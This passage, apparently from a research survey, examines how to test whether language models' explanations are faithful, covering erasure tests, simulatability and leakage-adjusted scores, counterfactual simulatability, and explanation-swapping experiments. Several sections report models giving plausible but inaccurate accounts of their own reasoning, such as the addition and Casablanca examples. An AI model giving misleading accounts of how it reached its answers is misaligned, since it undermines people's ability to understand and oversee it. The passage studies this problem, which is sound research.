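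Training an ordinary model on human rationales may improve its explanations without changing its decisions. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) found that people preferred a model's explanations after its attention was trained on human rationales. This is evidence that the explanations became more plausible, but it doesn't establish that the model's answers came to depend on the words annotators marked.

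A model can also be accurate without using the evidence that annotators marked. Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*, note that models for tasks like e-SNLI sometimes do surprisingly well from the second sentence alone. Such a model can correctly report a contradiction without using the first sentence, where annotators had to mark at least one word. (Researchers can also plant this kind of shortcut deliberately, so that they know the true reason for the model's answer.) Wang and Wang give a more extreme example, an untrained image network that classified only 0.1% of ordinary images correctly. After they altered each image to suit the network, too slightly for people to notice, it classified 99.96% correctly. The parts of an image that a person would mark could not explain that accuracy.

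Prasad and colleagues also compared eight models on sentence pairs that people wrote to fool a model. They measured how well each word's estimated influence matched the writers' explanations. ELECTRA-large was the most accurate model, at 58%, but its correlation with the human explanations was only 0.07 above chance. BERT-base had the highest correlation, at 0.21 above chance, with an accuracy of 48%. This is weaker evidence against the defence than it looks, because the correlations were calculated on pairs that the models got wrong, and a defender need only claim that human evidence is a good guess at what the model used when the model is right.

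When a model is wrong, the annotators' marks support a different answer from the one it gave. When Fayyaz and colleagues measured agreement, they asked models to explain the correct answer, even if a model had given another. That makes the comparison with annotators fair, but when the model was wrong, the score provides no information about the model's own decision.

### Do models identify their own evidence better than people do?

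Fayyaz and colleagues also compared the highlight rationales that models gave when prompted to name the important words with those from attribution methods, which calculate each word's influence from quantities inside the model. They then masked the chosen words and counted how often the answer changed. The task in a third dataset, MedicalBios, is to identify a medical worker's occupation from a short biography.

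Before training on the tasks, some models gave one answer so consistently that the test was useless. Masking every word changed fewer than 2% of the answers that Mistral and Llama-2 gave on e-SNLI and FEVER. The test worked better after training. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages of changed answers across the three open models.

| Words masked | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
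| Random words | 26.7 to 28.3 | 5.0 to 8.7 | 0.9 to 5.3 |
| Words the model named when prompted | 16.3 to 33.0 | 7.3 to 11.3 | 8.9 to 16.1 |
| Words chosen by Input×Gradient | 41.3 to 46.0 | 11.3 to 14.0 | 16.8 to 18.8 |
| Words marked by annotators | 50.0 to 51.0 | 14.3 to 18.7 | 14.2 to 22.3 |
| All words | 57.3 to 81.3 | 19.3 to 29.7 | 72.6 to 85.0 |

For every model on every dataset, erasing the words annotators marked changed more answers than erasing the words the model gave when prompted. It usually changed more answers than erasing the words chosen by attribution methods, too. People who had never seen these models could therefore pick out influential words better than the models' own explanations did. This supports the defence of human evidence as a guess about which words influence a model. We would also expect this result if erasure favours words that carry the meaning of the text.

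The prompted explanations probably did worse than they should have. Fayyaz and colleagues asked for as many words as the annotators had marked, but models sometimes named too few, or named words that were not in the text. Masking fewer words changes fewer answers, which may be why two of the models did worse than random choice on e-SNLI.

Brandl and Eberle reached a more favourable conclusion about self-explanations after testing Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and a Mistral model on film reviews, news reports of forced labour and claims about climate change. Kappa between the self-explanations and the annotators' rationales was mostly 0.4 to 0.6 for short English film reviews, which is moderate agreement, but only 0.12 to 0.24 for the climate claims. To test faithfulness, they masked words in the film reviews and news reports and tracked the model's confidence in its answer. The self-explanations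 were at least as faithful as the human rationales by this measure, especially for the first 10% of words masked, and attribution methods generally did worse.

Differences in method may account for much of the disagreement with Fayyaz and colleagues. Brandl and Eberle asked for explanations only when the model's answer was correct. Their attribution methods also gave a lot of weight to formatting, such as the marker for the beginning of a text, which the model needs but no person would cite as evidence. For human rationales and self-explanations, they searched for the words whose masking reduced the model's confidence most and masked those first, whereas for the attribution methods they followed each method's own ranking. When they masked the words of the self-explanations in random order, the model's confidence fell less.

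## If an explanation helps an observer guess the model's answer, is it faithful?

Erasure only works for explanations made of words from the input. To test a free-text explanation, researchers often check whether it helps someone else predict what the model does. They call this observer the simulator. It was originally a person and is now usually a language model. The standard measure is the simulatability gain:

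gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Accuracy here is how often the simulator's prediction matches the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If a simulator matches the model on 70% of inputs without explanations and 78% with them, the gain is 8 percentage points.

Some researchers compare the simulator's prediction with the correct answer rather than the model's answer. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* does this because the models in its experiments became too erratic to simulate when the researchers added noise. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) does the same, and reports that one set of generated explanations lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 43.9%. But this version measures how well an explanation supports the correct answer, so it can penalise a faithful explanation of a model's mistake, as other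 scores based on gold labels can.

### Explanations that give the answer away

In the simplest test, the simulator sees the explanation of the output it has to predict. It can then infer the answer from the explanation, a problem known as label leakage. For example, the film classifier outputs "positive" for the review with the moving performance. Explanation A cites the performance, so any simulator that recognises praise can infer the answer. Explanation B cites "director", which only ever comes with "positive", so a simulator that has seen a few earlier outputs can infer the answer too. A and B therefore produce the same gain, although only B is true. Simply stating "The answer is positive" would also produce that gain.

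*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* proposes a correction. The simulator is T5, a language model that the researchers trained to predict the explained model's outputs. During training they sometimes hid the input and sometimes the explanation, so that T5 could later make predictions from either one alone or from both. They count an explanation as leaking if T5 predicts the output correctly from the explanation alone. They then average the gain within each group and give the groups equal weight:

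adjusted score = (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for the others) / 2

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 10 points, while the other 10 don't leak and lower it by 20. The average gain across all 100 is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points, but the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is (10 − 20) / 2 = −5.

The weighting makes a large difference because most explanations leak the answer. T5 could recover it from about 85% of human explanations of commonsense questions and about 97% of those in e-SNLI. The other 3% or so of e-SNLI explanations therefore determine half of the score. The researchers wanted to measure what an explanation contributes besides revealing the answer, though they don't regard leakage as a fault, since a good explanation often makes the answer obvious.

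They compared human explanations with those of four systems. For the human explanations, the simulator had to predict the answer that the person was explaining. The table gives the simulator's accuracy when given the explanation, and the adjusted score in percentage points.

| Source of the explanations | e-SNLI: accuracy | e-SNLI: adjusted score | Commonsense: accuracy | Commonsense: adjusted score |
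|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| Separate explainer, one explanation per possible answer | 99.8% | 6.7 | 88.5% | 10.3 |
| Separate explainer, before any answer | 93.9% | 0.6 | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| Same model, given its own answer | 99.97% | 4.3 | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Same model, not given its own answer | 93.7% | −15.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 |

The simulator's accuracy alone would be a poor guide. On the commonsense questions, the simulator was most accurate with explanations from a model that had been given its own answer, but those explanations had a slightly negative adjusted score. The worst scores came from explanations that didn't leak the answer and led the simulator to a wrong one.

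The best system did about as well as people, given margins of error of roughly 2 to 5 points. It writes a justification for every possible answer, and a second model reads them before choosing an answer. The justifications may well influence that choice, but the score doesn't test this, because it would be the same if the second model ignored them and chose the same answers.

The scores also depend on the simulator. When the researchers replaced T5 with RoBERTa, the score for human explanations in e-SNLI fell from 4.3 to −1.1. They also acted as the simulator themselves for 600 cases, and their gains correlated with T5's at only 0.29. T5 missed 87 of the 428 explanations they considered leaking.

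### What the correction leaves in place

Explanations that leak the model's answer still earn credit for leaking it, even when they are scored as a separate group. In one commonsense question, John finds his old water hose near his car, and the simulator has to predict where the model thinks he found it. The explanation reads "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses." The claim is absurd, but it contains the answer, and it turned a wrong prediction by T5 into a right one, earning the maximum gain within the leaking group.

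A simulator that can find the model's answer in the explanation will nearly always predict it correctly. The average gain in the leaking group is therefore close to the share of cases that the simulator would have got wrong from the input alone. This means the gain depends mostly on how hard the questions are, and hardly at all on what else the explanations contain.

*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested the correction with deliberately empty explanations. Some stated only the correct answer, and others combined the question and answer into a single statement. On commonsense questions, the bare answers had an adjusted score of 0.506 (on a scale from −1 to 1) and the restatements 0.425, both above the 0.365 for human explanations. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the restatements scored 0.131 and the human explanations 0.024. The bare answers had no score on that set because all of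 them leaked, which left no explanations in the non-leaking group.

*REV* (2022) proposes measuring what an explanation adds to such a restatement. That helped on the commonsense questions, but on the yes-or-no questions it still ranked bare answers above human explanations. Jiang and colleagues' own method uses a small model to find the words that reveal the answer, has another model rewrite them to suit each possible answer, and trains the simulator to ignore those changes. It ranked human explanations well above both kinds of empty explanation, and adding the answer to a human explanation hardly changed its score. But this method measures how much new information an explanation provides in support of the correct answer, and a well-informed argument can provide that without containing anything true about the model.

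### Hiding the explanation during the test

Another remedy is to let the simulator learn from explained examples and then test it on new inputs without explanations. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, did this with a classifier of film reviews that was 93.5% accurate. They trained other models, called students, to imitate the classifier. Some students also learned to attend to the words that an explanation method had highlighted. After training on 1,000 reviews, students matched the classifier on 91.5% of new reviews if they had trained without highlights, 91.3% if they had trained with highlights from LIME, and 93.9% if they had trained with highlights based on the classifier's attention.

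They also tried a code that would defeat the simpler test. It highlighted the first tenth of the words in a review when the output was positive and the next tenth when it was negative. A simulator that saw those highlights during the test could predict every output. The student saw them only during training, which reduced its accuracy to 82.8%.

This removes direct leakage, but plausible highlights could still score well by teaching the student the task. Pruthi and colleagues trained other students to predict human judgements of film reviews, and found that highlights marked by people raised accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5% with 600 training reviews. A student that gets better at recognising praise will also get better at predicting any classifier that usually recognises praise, even if the highlights aren't the words the classifier used.

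Results from the two designs may also disagree. In a test with changed inputs, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found weak or negative correlations between the two sets of results for explanations that put word-importance scores into fixed sentence templates.

### Simulators that already know the task

A simulator that can do the task itself will predict an accurate model well without any explanation. The effect on the score depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose the film classifier agrees with human judgement on 95% of a set of reviews, and its outputs are evenly split. Without explanations, the simulator judges each review for itself and matches the classifier 95% of the time. If it learns from A, it looks for praise and does no better. If it learns from B, it looks for "director" and always matches the classifier. If it learns from the false explanation that cites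 "from", and applies that rule, it matches the classifier about half the time.

The table compares these gains, in percentage points, with those on a set where the classifier is wrong about half of the reviews.

| Explanation | True of the classifier? | Gain when the classifier is 95% accurate | Gain when it is 50% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "director" (B) | Yes | 5 | 50 |
| "moving performance" (A) | No | 0 | 0 |
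| "from" | No | −45 | 0 |

On the ordinary reviews, A scores 45 points above an equally false explanation and only 5 below the true one. In this example, including enough of the classifier's mistakes removes the plausibility component. Hase and Bansal balanced their items this way. In one part of their study, students learned from explained examples and then predicted outputs for new inputs. None of the five methods clearly helped, and the changes in accuracy ranged from −2.6 to +5.7 points.

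In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) measured how much a simulator's prior knowledge distorts the gain. They used the model's output as the explanation, which fully reveals the answer whether the model is right or wrong, so the gain should be about the same in both cases. Across three datasets, it differed by 23 to 33 points with simulators pretrained on large amounts of text, but by only 2 to 6 points with simulators trained from scratch on the model's outputs. On e-SNLI, the pretrained simulator's accuracy rose by only 9 points when it was told the answer, compared with 55 for the one trained from scratch, presumably because the pretrained simulator could already guess most of the answers.

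The drawback of training a simulator from scratch is that it has little of the background knowledge needed to understand an ordinary explanation. Chan and colleagues also tried to remove people's prior knowledge by replacing every letter with the next one in the alphabet, so "hello" became "ifmmp". The gain from being told the answer rose from 52 to 72 points.

They regard simulation by people as a measure of plausibility, because it depends on how well an explanation fits those people's reasoning. Simulation by a language model measures faithfulness only if the simulator reasons much like the explained model. The explained model can't be its own simulator, since it would predict its outputs perfectly without an explanation.

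### Do language models use the explanations?

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these controls in one test. A language model reads a description of the task and 20 examples of a classifier's inputs and outputs, sometimes with explanations. It then predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new inputs without explanations. The classifier gets about half of the 40 inputs wrong. The explanations describe concepts, which are patterns in the classifier's internal activity, by listing words that activate them. For example, one concept in an occupation classifier is described by the words "attorney", "lawyer" and "counsel".

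These explanations made no clear difference when the simulator, GPT-4o-mini, could see the class names. The researchers suspected that the simulator was simply doing the classification task itself.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined this suspicion with six datasets and four newer simulators. In addition to the concept explanations, they tested LIME's word-importance scores and free-text justifications written by a small language model. The model being explained is right on half of the test items, so a simulator that always gives the correct label scores 0.5. But simulators that saw only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

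Matching all of the classifier's correct outputs would give such a simulator only 0.5 of its score. The other 0.2 must come from the classifier's mistakes, which make up half of the items, so the simulator must have predicted at least 40% of them. The film classifier's errors are easy to separate from a reader's judgement because its rule is so odd, but a real classifier may confuse a physician with a surgeon for reasons that would also confuse a language model. Balancing the items doesn't remove the simulator's prior knowledge of which mistakes are likely.

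Explanations added little to the scores. For three of the four simulators, concepts generally improved scores by 1 to 3 percentage points. LIME significantly improved scores (in the statistical sense) for only one simulator, and free-text justifications didn't reliably improve them for any. For the fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, every kind of explanation lowered the average score. On average, a simulator gave the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time under any two prompts, even when one contained examples with explanations and the other only the class names.

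The content of the explanations sometimes seemed not to matter. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the main concept for dentists with words like "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against being a dentist. Both methods averaged a score of 0.712.

On IMDB film reviews, the simulators' answers matched the correct labels almost perfectly but matched the classifier's output only 45% to 53% of the time. Telling a simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even when it disagreed, generally lowered the simulator's score. Explanations helped most with classes that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

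Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulators mainly solve the task themselves, and that explanations change few of their predictions. They don't claim that simulators ignore explanations entirely, and they can't rule out that the explanations contained little useful information. Either way, high simulation accuracy is weak evidence of faithfulness. A small gain in accuracy from adding explanations is also hard to interpret, because even a faithful explanation can't improve the predictions of a simulator that doesn't use it.

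### Why hiding the class names fails

*ConSim* also controls for this problem by replacing names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". The simulator can then no longer answer from the task description alone, and has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations. With this control, the explanations did produce a clear gain in the original experiments.

But an explanation can produce that gain by revealing what the labels mean. To show this, Poché and colleagues added a baseline whose only concepts are the class names, so it explains an output of "surgeon" with the concept "surgeon". This baseline raised the score over no explanation by just 0.002 when the class names were visible, but by 0.138 when they were hidden, beating the best real method by 0.022. Once the explanations reveal that Class_0 means "surgeon", the simulator can go back to classifying the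 biographies itself.

Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because "teeth" identifies a dentist almost as well as "dentist" does. The test would still reward explanations that sound like the class they explain, so plausibility again affects the score. If the film classifier's outputs were Class_0 and Class_1, explanation A would suggest that Class_0 means a favourable review. Explanation B states the real rule but gives no such hint. It would score higher than A only if the simulator applied an odd rule instead of its own judgement, which the earlier results give little reason to expect.

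A sensible justification of the correct answer can therefore get credit without describing the model. It may contain the answer, reveal what a hidden label means, or make the simulator better at the task. The size of this effect depends heavily on the experiment's design. In the 2026 experiments, free-text justifications got almost no credit when the class names were visible. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, empty restatements scored higher than human explanations.

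### Which controls help?

Poché and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Include a large share of the model's mistakes. This stops a simulator from scoring well just by giving correct answers, though it can still predict mistakes that it would make itself.
- Add a baseline that only reveals the label. If it beats the real explanations, the ranking may reflect leakage. The baseline exposes the problem but doesn't correct the other scores.
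- Use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report their results separately. A reader can then see when a result depends on one of them, as with Llama-3.1-8B.
- Repeat the test with enough different samples, and report the size of each gain as well as its statistical significance. A gain of one point can be significant and still too small to matter.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve from what it already knows. This deals most directly with prior knowledge, and leaves more room for an explanation to help.

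Their own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering. More capable models may use explanations better, but they can also solve more tasks without them.

With these controls, a large gain would be evidence that an explanation carries information about the model's behaviour. If a simulator learns from explanation B and then correctly predicts that the classifier will label "The director should be ashamed" positive, that prediction can't have come from knowledge of films. But an explanation can help a simulator predict an output without giving the model's reason for it, as with the misleading account of the bail classifier.

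## Is predicting the model's behaviour on changed inputs a better test?

An explanation can easily reveal the answer it explains, but it is less likely to reveal the model's answer to a different question. Researchers can therefore show a simulator an input, the model's answer and its explanation, and ask how the model will respond to a changed version of the input. They call this counterfactual simulatability. Hase and Bansal tested it on film reviews and income records, with students as the simulators. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) extended it to language models' free-text explanations.

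In one example, a user asks GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon in it, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answers yes, and explains that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when asked, GPT-4 says it is not. A rater would probably like the explanation, because it is coherent and its facts are right, and would discover the problem only by asking the second question.

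### Precision and generality

For each explanation of an answer to a general-knowledge question, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write ten related yes-or-no questions. Annotators then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each of them, using common sense to fill any gaps. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model will say pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores. "Omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about pigs and chopsticks. The researchers discarded the questions without an implied answer, which were about four in ten, and put the rest to the model. They then calculated two scores:

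precision = share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of the remaining questions

If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives five of them, the explanation's precision is 0.83. Generality matters because an explanation could be precise but imply answers to very few questions. "Muslims do not consume pork" applies to a narrower range of questions than "humans do not consume meat".

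Precision on the general-knowledge questions was between 77% and 84%, depending on the model and the type of explanation, compared with 50% for random guessing. Chen and colleagues had expected chains of thought to be more precise than explanations written after the answer, because the model's answer follows from the text of the chain. They found no clear difference.

To check that precision can detect bad explanations, they took questions that a model had answered correctly and made it justify the other answer. Precision fell from 83.4% for normal explanations to 38.2% for these forced ones. But a forced explanation both misrepresents the model and supports a wrong answer. A simulator that relies on it will predict wrong answers to the related questions too, while the model mostly gives right ones. The check therefore doesn't show whether precision would detect an explanation that misrepresents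 the model but supports the right answer, as explanation A does for the film classifier.

Precision also doesn't account for what a simulator could predict without the explanation. Someone who knows that GPT-4 is usually right about general knowledge could predict many of its answers from that alone.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues, the researchers behind *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add this comparison. In their test the simulator always sees the original input, the model's answer to it and the changed input. It predicts the model's answer to the changed input once without the explanation and once with it. Their score is

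Normalized Simulatability Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the largest improvement possible, so the score is the share of the simulator's errors that the explanations remove, minus any new errors they cause. It is 1 if the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 if they leave accuracy unchanged, and negative if they lower it. For Qwen 3 32B, the average accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%, a gain of 10.3 points (calculated before rounding) out of a possible 28.8, which gives a score of 35.6%.

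Mayne and colleagues took their changed inputs from existing data, because inputs written or edited by a language model can be incoherent or test the wrong thing. For example, suppose a model's answer is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation compares their weights. The changed question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the simulator needs the weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

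They used seven datasets, including records of heart patients, employees and people in the 1994 US census, and turned each record into a short description with a yes-or-no question. For most datasets, they paired each record with another real one that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age. They handled a set of moral dilemmas separately because it is structured differently. They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset, or 7,000 in total.

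They tested 18 models with five simulators. Every model's explanations helped on average, with scores from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. But scores varied a lot between tasks. The mean score across models was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it followed a principle of not intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve into the men. All five simulators were wrong after reading the explanation in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading, but the count doesn't require the simulators to have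 been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may just have been hard to predict.

A score can also fall below 1 because models sometimes give different answers to the same question, which no explanation of a single answer can fully predict. The researchers estimated that a simulator that knew each model's most common answer would score 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were about 35% for both, so this randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

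### How much can a false explanation earn?

Plausibility can affect this score. Suppose a simulator reads a review that the film classifier labelled "positive", and then predicts the classifier's labels for 100 changed reviews. The classifier's real rule is to label a review "positive" if it contains the word "director", whereas an ordinary reader would look for praise. The two rules give the same label to 80 of the 100 reviews. Without an explanation, the simulator predicts 70 labels correctly.

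Explanation A cites the moving performance, which suggests the ordinary rule. A simulator that applies this rule consistently predicts 80 of the 100 cases correctly, so A scores (80 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 0.33. Explanation B cites "director", so the simulator predicts all 100 correctly and B scores 1. The test ranks B, the true explanation, first, but A, the false one, scores as high as the better models in the experiment by Mayne and colleagues.

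A's score depends on how often the two rules agree. The middle column of the table keeps the simulator's unaided accuracy at 70. In practice that accuracy would probably change with the rate of agreement, so the last column assumes that the unaided simulator applies the ordinary rule but misjudges one review in six. B scores 1 in every case.

| Reviews on which the rules agree, out of 100 | A's score if unaided accuracy stays at 70 | A's score if unaided accuracy changes too |
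|---|---|---|
| 60 | −0.33 | 0.08 |
| 70 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 80 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 90 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The more a model behaves as people expect, the higher a conventional but false explanation of it will score. As in the simpler test, the equally false explanation that cites "from" does not have this advantage. If half of the reviews contain "director" and "from" occurs independently of it, a simulator that applied the "from" rule would get about 50 right, and the explanation would score −0.67, one point below A. A simulator might well ignore such an odd explanation, which would then score 0, or 0.33 below A.

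Here too, researchers could reduce A's score by including more reviews on which the rules disagree. They don't know the rule a real model follows, so they would have to look for inputs on which the model's answers surprise people. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* balances the correct labels among the changed inputs, which makes it harder to do well by always predicting the same answer. But balancing them doesn't ensure that the model's answers often differ from what a sensible reader would expect.

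In the example, A helps by making the simulator consistent, and something similar may have happened in the real experiment. When a model's answer stayed the same on the changed input, simulators wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* presents this as explanations correcting a bias in the simulators, which benefits anyone using the explanations. But any sensible reason could produce some of this improvement, because a reason suggests which differences between two patients to ignore.

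The better simulators also gained less from the explanations. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were right 78% to 79% of the time without explanations and gained about 5 points, while the three others started at 65% to 68% and gained 11 or 12. When the gains are divided by the possible improvement, the scores calculated from these averages still differ, at about 24% for the better simulators and 33% to 36% for the others. The same explanations can therefore look more or less faithful depending on the simulator.

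### Swapping the explanations

Mayne and colleagues recognised that any plausible explanation might help a simulator, whichever model wrote it. To test this, they replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the original question. The simulators still had to predict the first model's answer to the changed input. If a model's own explanation contains information specific to that model, it should help more than one from another model.

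It did for all five families. The table gives the average scores for the three best models in each family and the share of the gain that remained after the swap.

| Model family | Own explanation | Borrowed explanation | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

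A model's own explanation has an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which is statistically reliable in each model family. But most of the gain remains when the explanation comes from a different model that has no information about the one being explained.

One reading is that most of the improvement in prediction comes from generic plausible reasons. For example, a borrowed explanation of a heart diagnosis mentions age and chest pain, which leads the simulator to apply the usual medical criteria more consistently. Its predictions then improve because most models roughly follow those criteria. A model's own explanation could help for the same reason, even if it described the model no more accurately than the borrowed one.

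The other reading is that the models share their criteria. They learned from similar text, and the researchers swapped explanations only between models that had given the same answer. If two models both decide mainly by age and chest pain, an explanation that is true of one is also true of the other. The swapped explanation's score would then reflect its faithfulness rather than its plausibility.

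Both readings are possible in the film example. If explanation A comes from a genuine sentiment classifier, it is true of that classifier but false of the "director" classifier, where it still scores 0.33. If explanation B comes from another "director" classifier, it is true of both and scores 1. For a real model, we know the score but not which case applies. The 88% to 95% therefore doesn't estimate the plausibility component, which could be anywhere from almost nothing to most of the score.

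A different control could help decide between these readings. The researchers could find a feature that a model ignores, by checking that its answer stays the same whenever that feature changes, and then write a convincing explanation that cites the feature. They would know this explanation was false, so if it still produced most of the gain, the first reading would be much more likely.

In individual cases, models do differ in ways that their explanations reveal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The changed record described someone with more education and a longer time at the company, and the two models gave different answers. All five simulators predicted each model's new answer correctly from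 its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

Mayne and colleagues take the overall advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, which an outsider couldn't work out from their inputs and outputs. They suggest that models may be able to observe their own reasoning, or may have learned facts about their own behaviour during training. But the control doesn't quite support the comparison with an outsider, because the models that supplied the borrowed explanations were explaining their own answers and had not studied the other model's behaviour. An outsider who had seen a few hundred of the other model's answers might do better than those models did, and perhaps better than the model itself.

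*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* describes a similar swap with three small open models, which answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The changed input was another question about the same passage, and GPT-5 mini was the simulator. A model's own chain of thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. Using another model's chain instead preserved 79% to 98% of that gain. On a measure that gives partial credit, Mistral's chains helped predict Qwen's answers slightly more than Qwen's own did. The paper concludes that the gain comes mainly from information about the task and less from information about the particular model.

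In that experiment the simulator did not see the passage, so a chain of thought that quoted it could supply facts the simulator needed. For one model, explanations raised exact matches by about 4.5 points even when they cited sentences chosen at random, with no connection to the model's decision, compared with 16.9 points when they cited the sentences that had most influenced its answer.

### Other observers and other kinds of output

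Hong and Roth (2026) also tested people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asking 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers to changed yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4% with them. The explanations clearly had more effect on participants' average confidence, which rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy may well be chance, and Hong and Roth note that their sample was too small to establish effects of this size.

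Participants also wrote down why they made each prediction. They tended to do well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. But some gave up a correct guess because of a convincing detail that turned out not to matter. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

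Language models acting as simulators in the same study gained far more than people did. Explanations raised a weaker simulator's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average, and a stronger one's by about 15. The simulators could decline to predict, so some of the improvement may come from explanations making them decline less often. Hong and Roth also compared simulators with people on the same questions, and found that a simulator and a person made the same prediction only about 60% of the time. A large gain for a language model is therefore poor evidence that an explanation would help a human reader.

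How much explanations help also depends on how researchers change the question. Hong and Roth compared questions written freely by language models with more controlled changes, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact. Explanations changed people's accuracy by −2 to +1 points on the freely written questions and by +2 to +6 points on the controlled ones. When the change added a fact, explanations helped the weaker simulator, but the stronger one had less to gain because it could already predict 62.7% of those answers without an explanation.

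All of these tests use questions with short answers. Nobody can predict the exact words of a model's summary, so a simulator needs something less specific to predict. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each explanation into small units, such as "include the key event" and "include quotes". They then gave the model a new article that contained all these elements and counted how many appeared in the model's summary.

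Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions, where explanations linked particular symptoms to particular advice. When the researchers included the original explanation in the prompt, precision rose to 1.00. They conclude that the medical scores were low because the model failed to follow its own explanations, and that the method may suit tasks that depend on skill better than tasks that depend on knowledge.

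The high scores for summaries are less impressive than they look, because almost any competent summary includes the key event. An explanation that says the model includes it will be precise for nearly every model, and someone could write it without having seen the model. Subtracting a baseline, as Mayne and colleagues do, would remove much of the score such an explanation gets. Chen and colleagues suggest another approach, in which the simulator has to pick out the model's real output from among fakes. If the fakes were good summaries by other models, that explanation would not help the simulator choose.

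### Is prediction what faithfulness means?

Researchers who run nearly the same test disagree about what it measures. Mayne and colleagues call their score a measure of faithfulness, on the principle that a faithful explanation lets an observer learn the model's decision criteria and therefore predict its behaviour on related inputs. They compare a self-explanation to LIME's simple approximation of a model, which people judge by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour near one input. Hong and Roth say that their results concern usefulness, and that an explanation can help people predict a model's behaviour without describing its internal process.

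The principle that a faithful explanation will help with prediction is hard to dispute. But to treat a high score as evidence of faithfulness, we need the reverse, that any explanation that helps with prediction is faithful. Explanation A is a counterexample, since it helps whenever praise and the word "director" occur together often enough.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59 is a harder case. It described the method taught in school, which correctly predicts the model's answer to every sum that the model gets right. The explanation's precision would be nearly perfect, but its gain would be about zero because any simulator can already add. The explanation is faithful if faithfulness concerns only which answers the model gives to which inputs, but not if it concerns how the model produces them. The model doesn't add this way, and testing it on more sums may never reveal that. Mayne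 and colleagues write about decision-making criteria, a term that fits a diagnosis based on age and chest pain much better than it fits addition.

An accurate explanation doesn't always help an observer predict what the model will do. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights describe it perfectly, yet no person could predict anything from them. They regard simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a human has to make the predictions. An accurate explanation may therefore score low because the person reading it can't use it.

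Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to user performance applies less directly here. Users of their fictional heat map only had to decide whether to accept the model's answer. A simulator has to predict that answer even when it is wrong, and the heat map's random words would be little help in predicting the answer on a changed input. The general worry still applies, because in the film example the simulator benefits from a correlation between the plausible rule and the model's behaviour.

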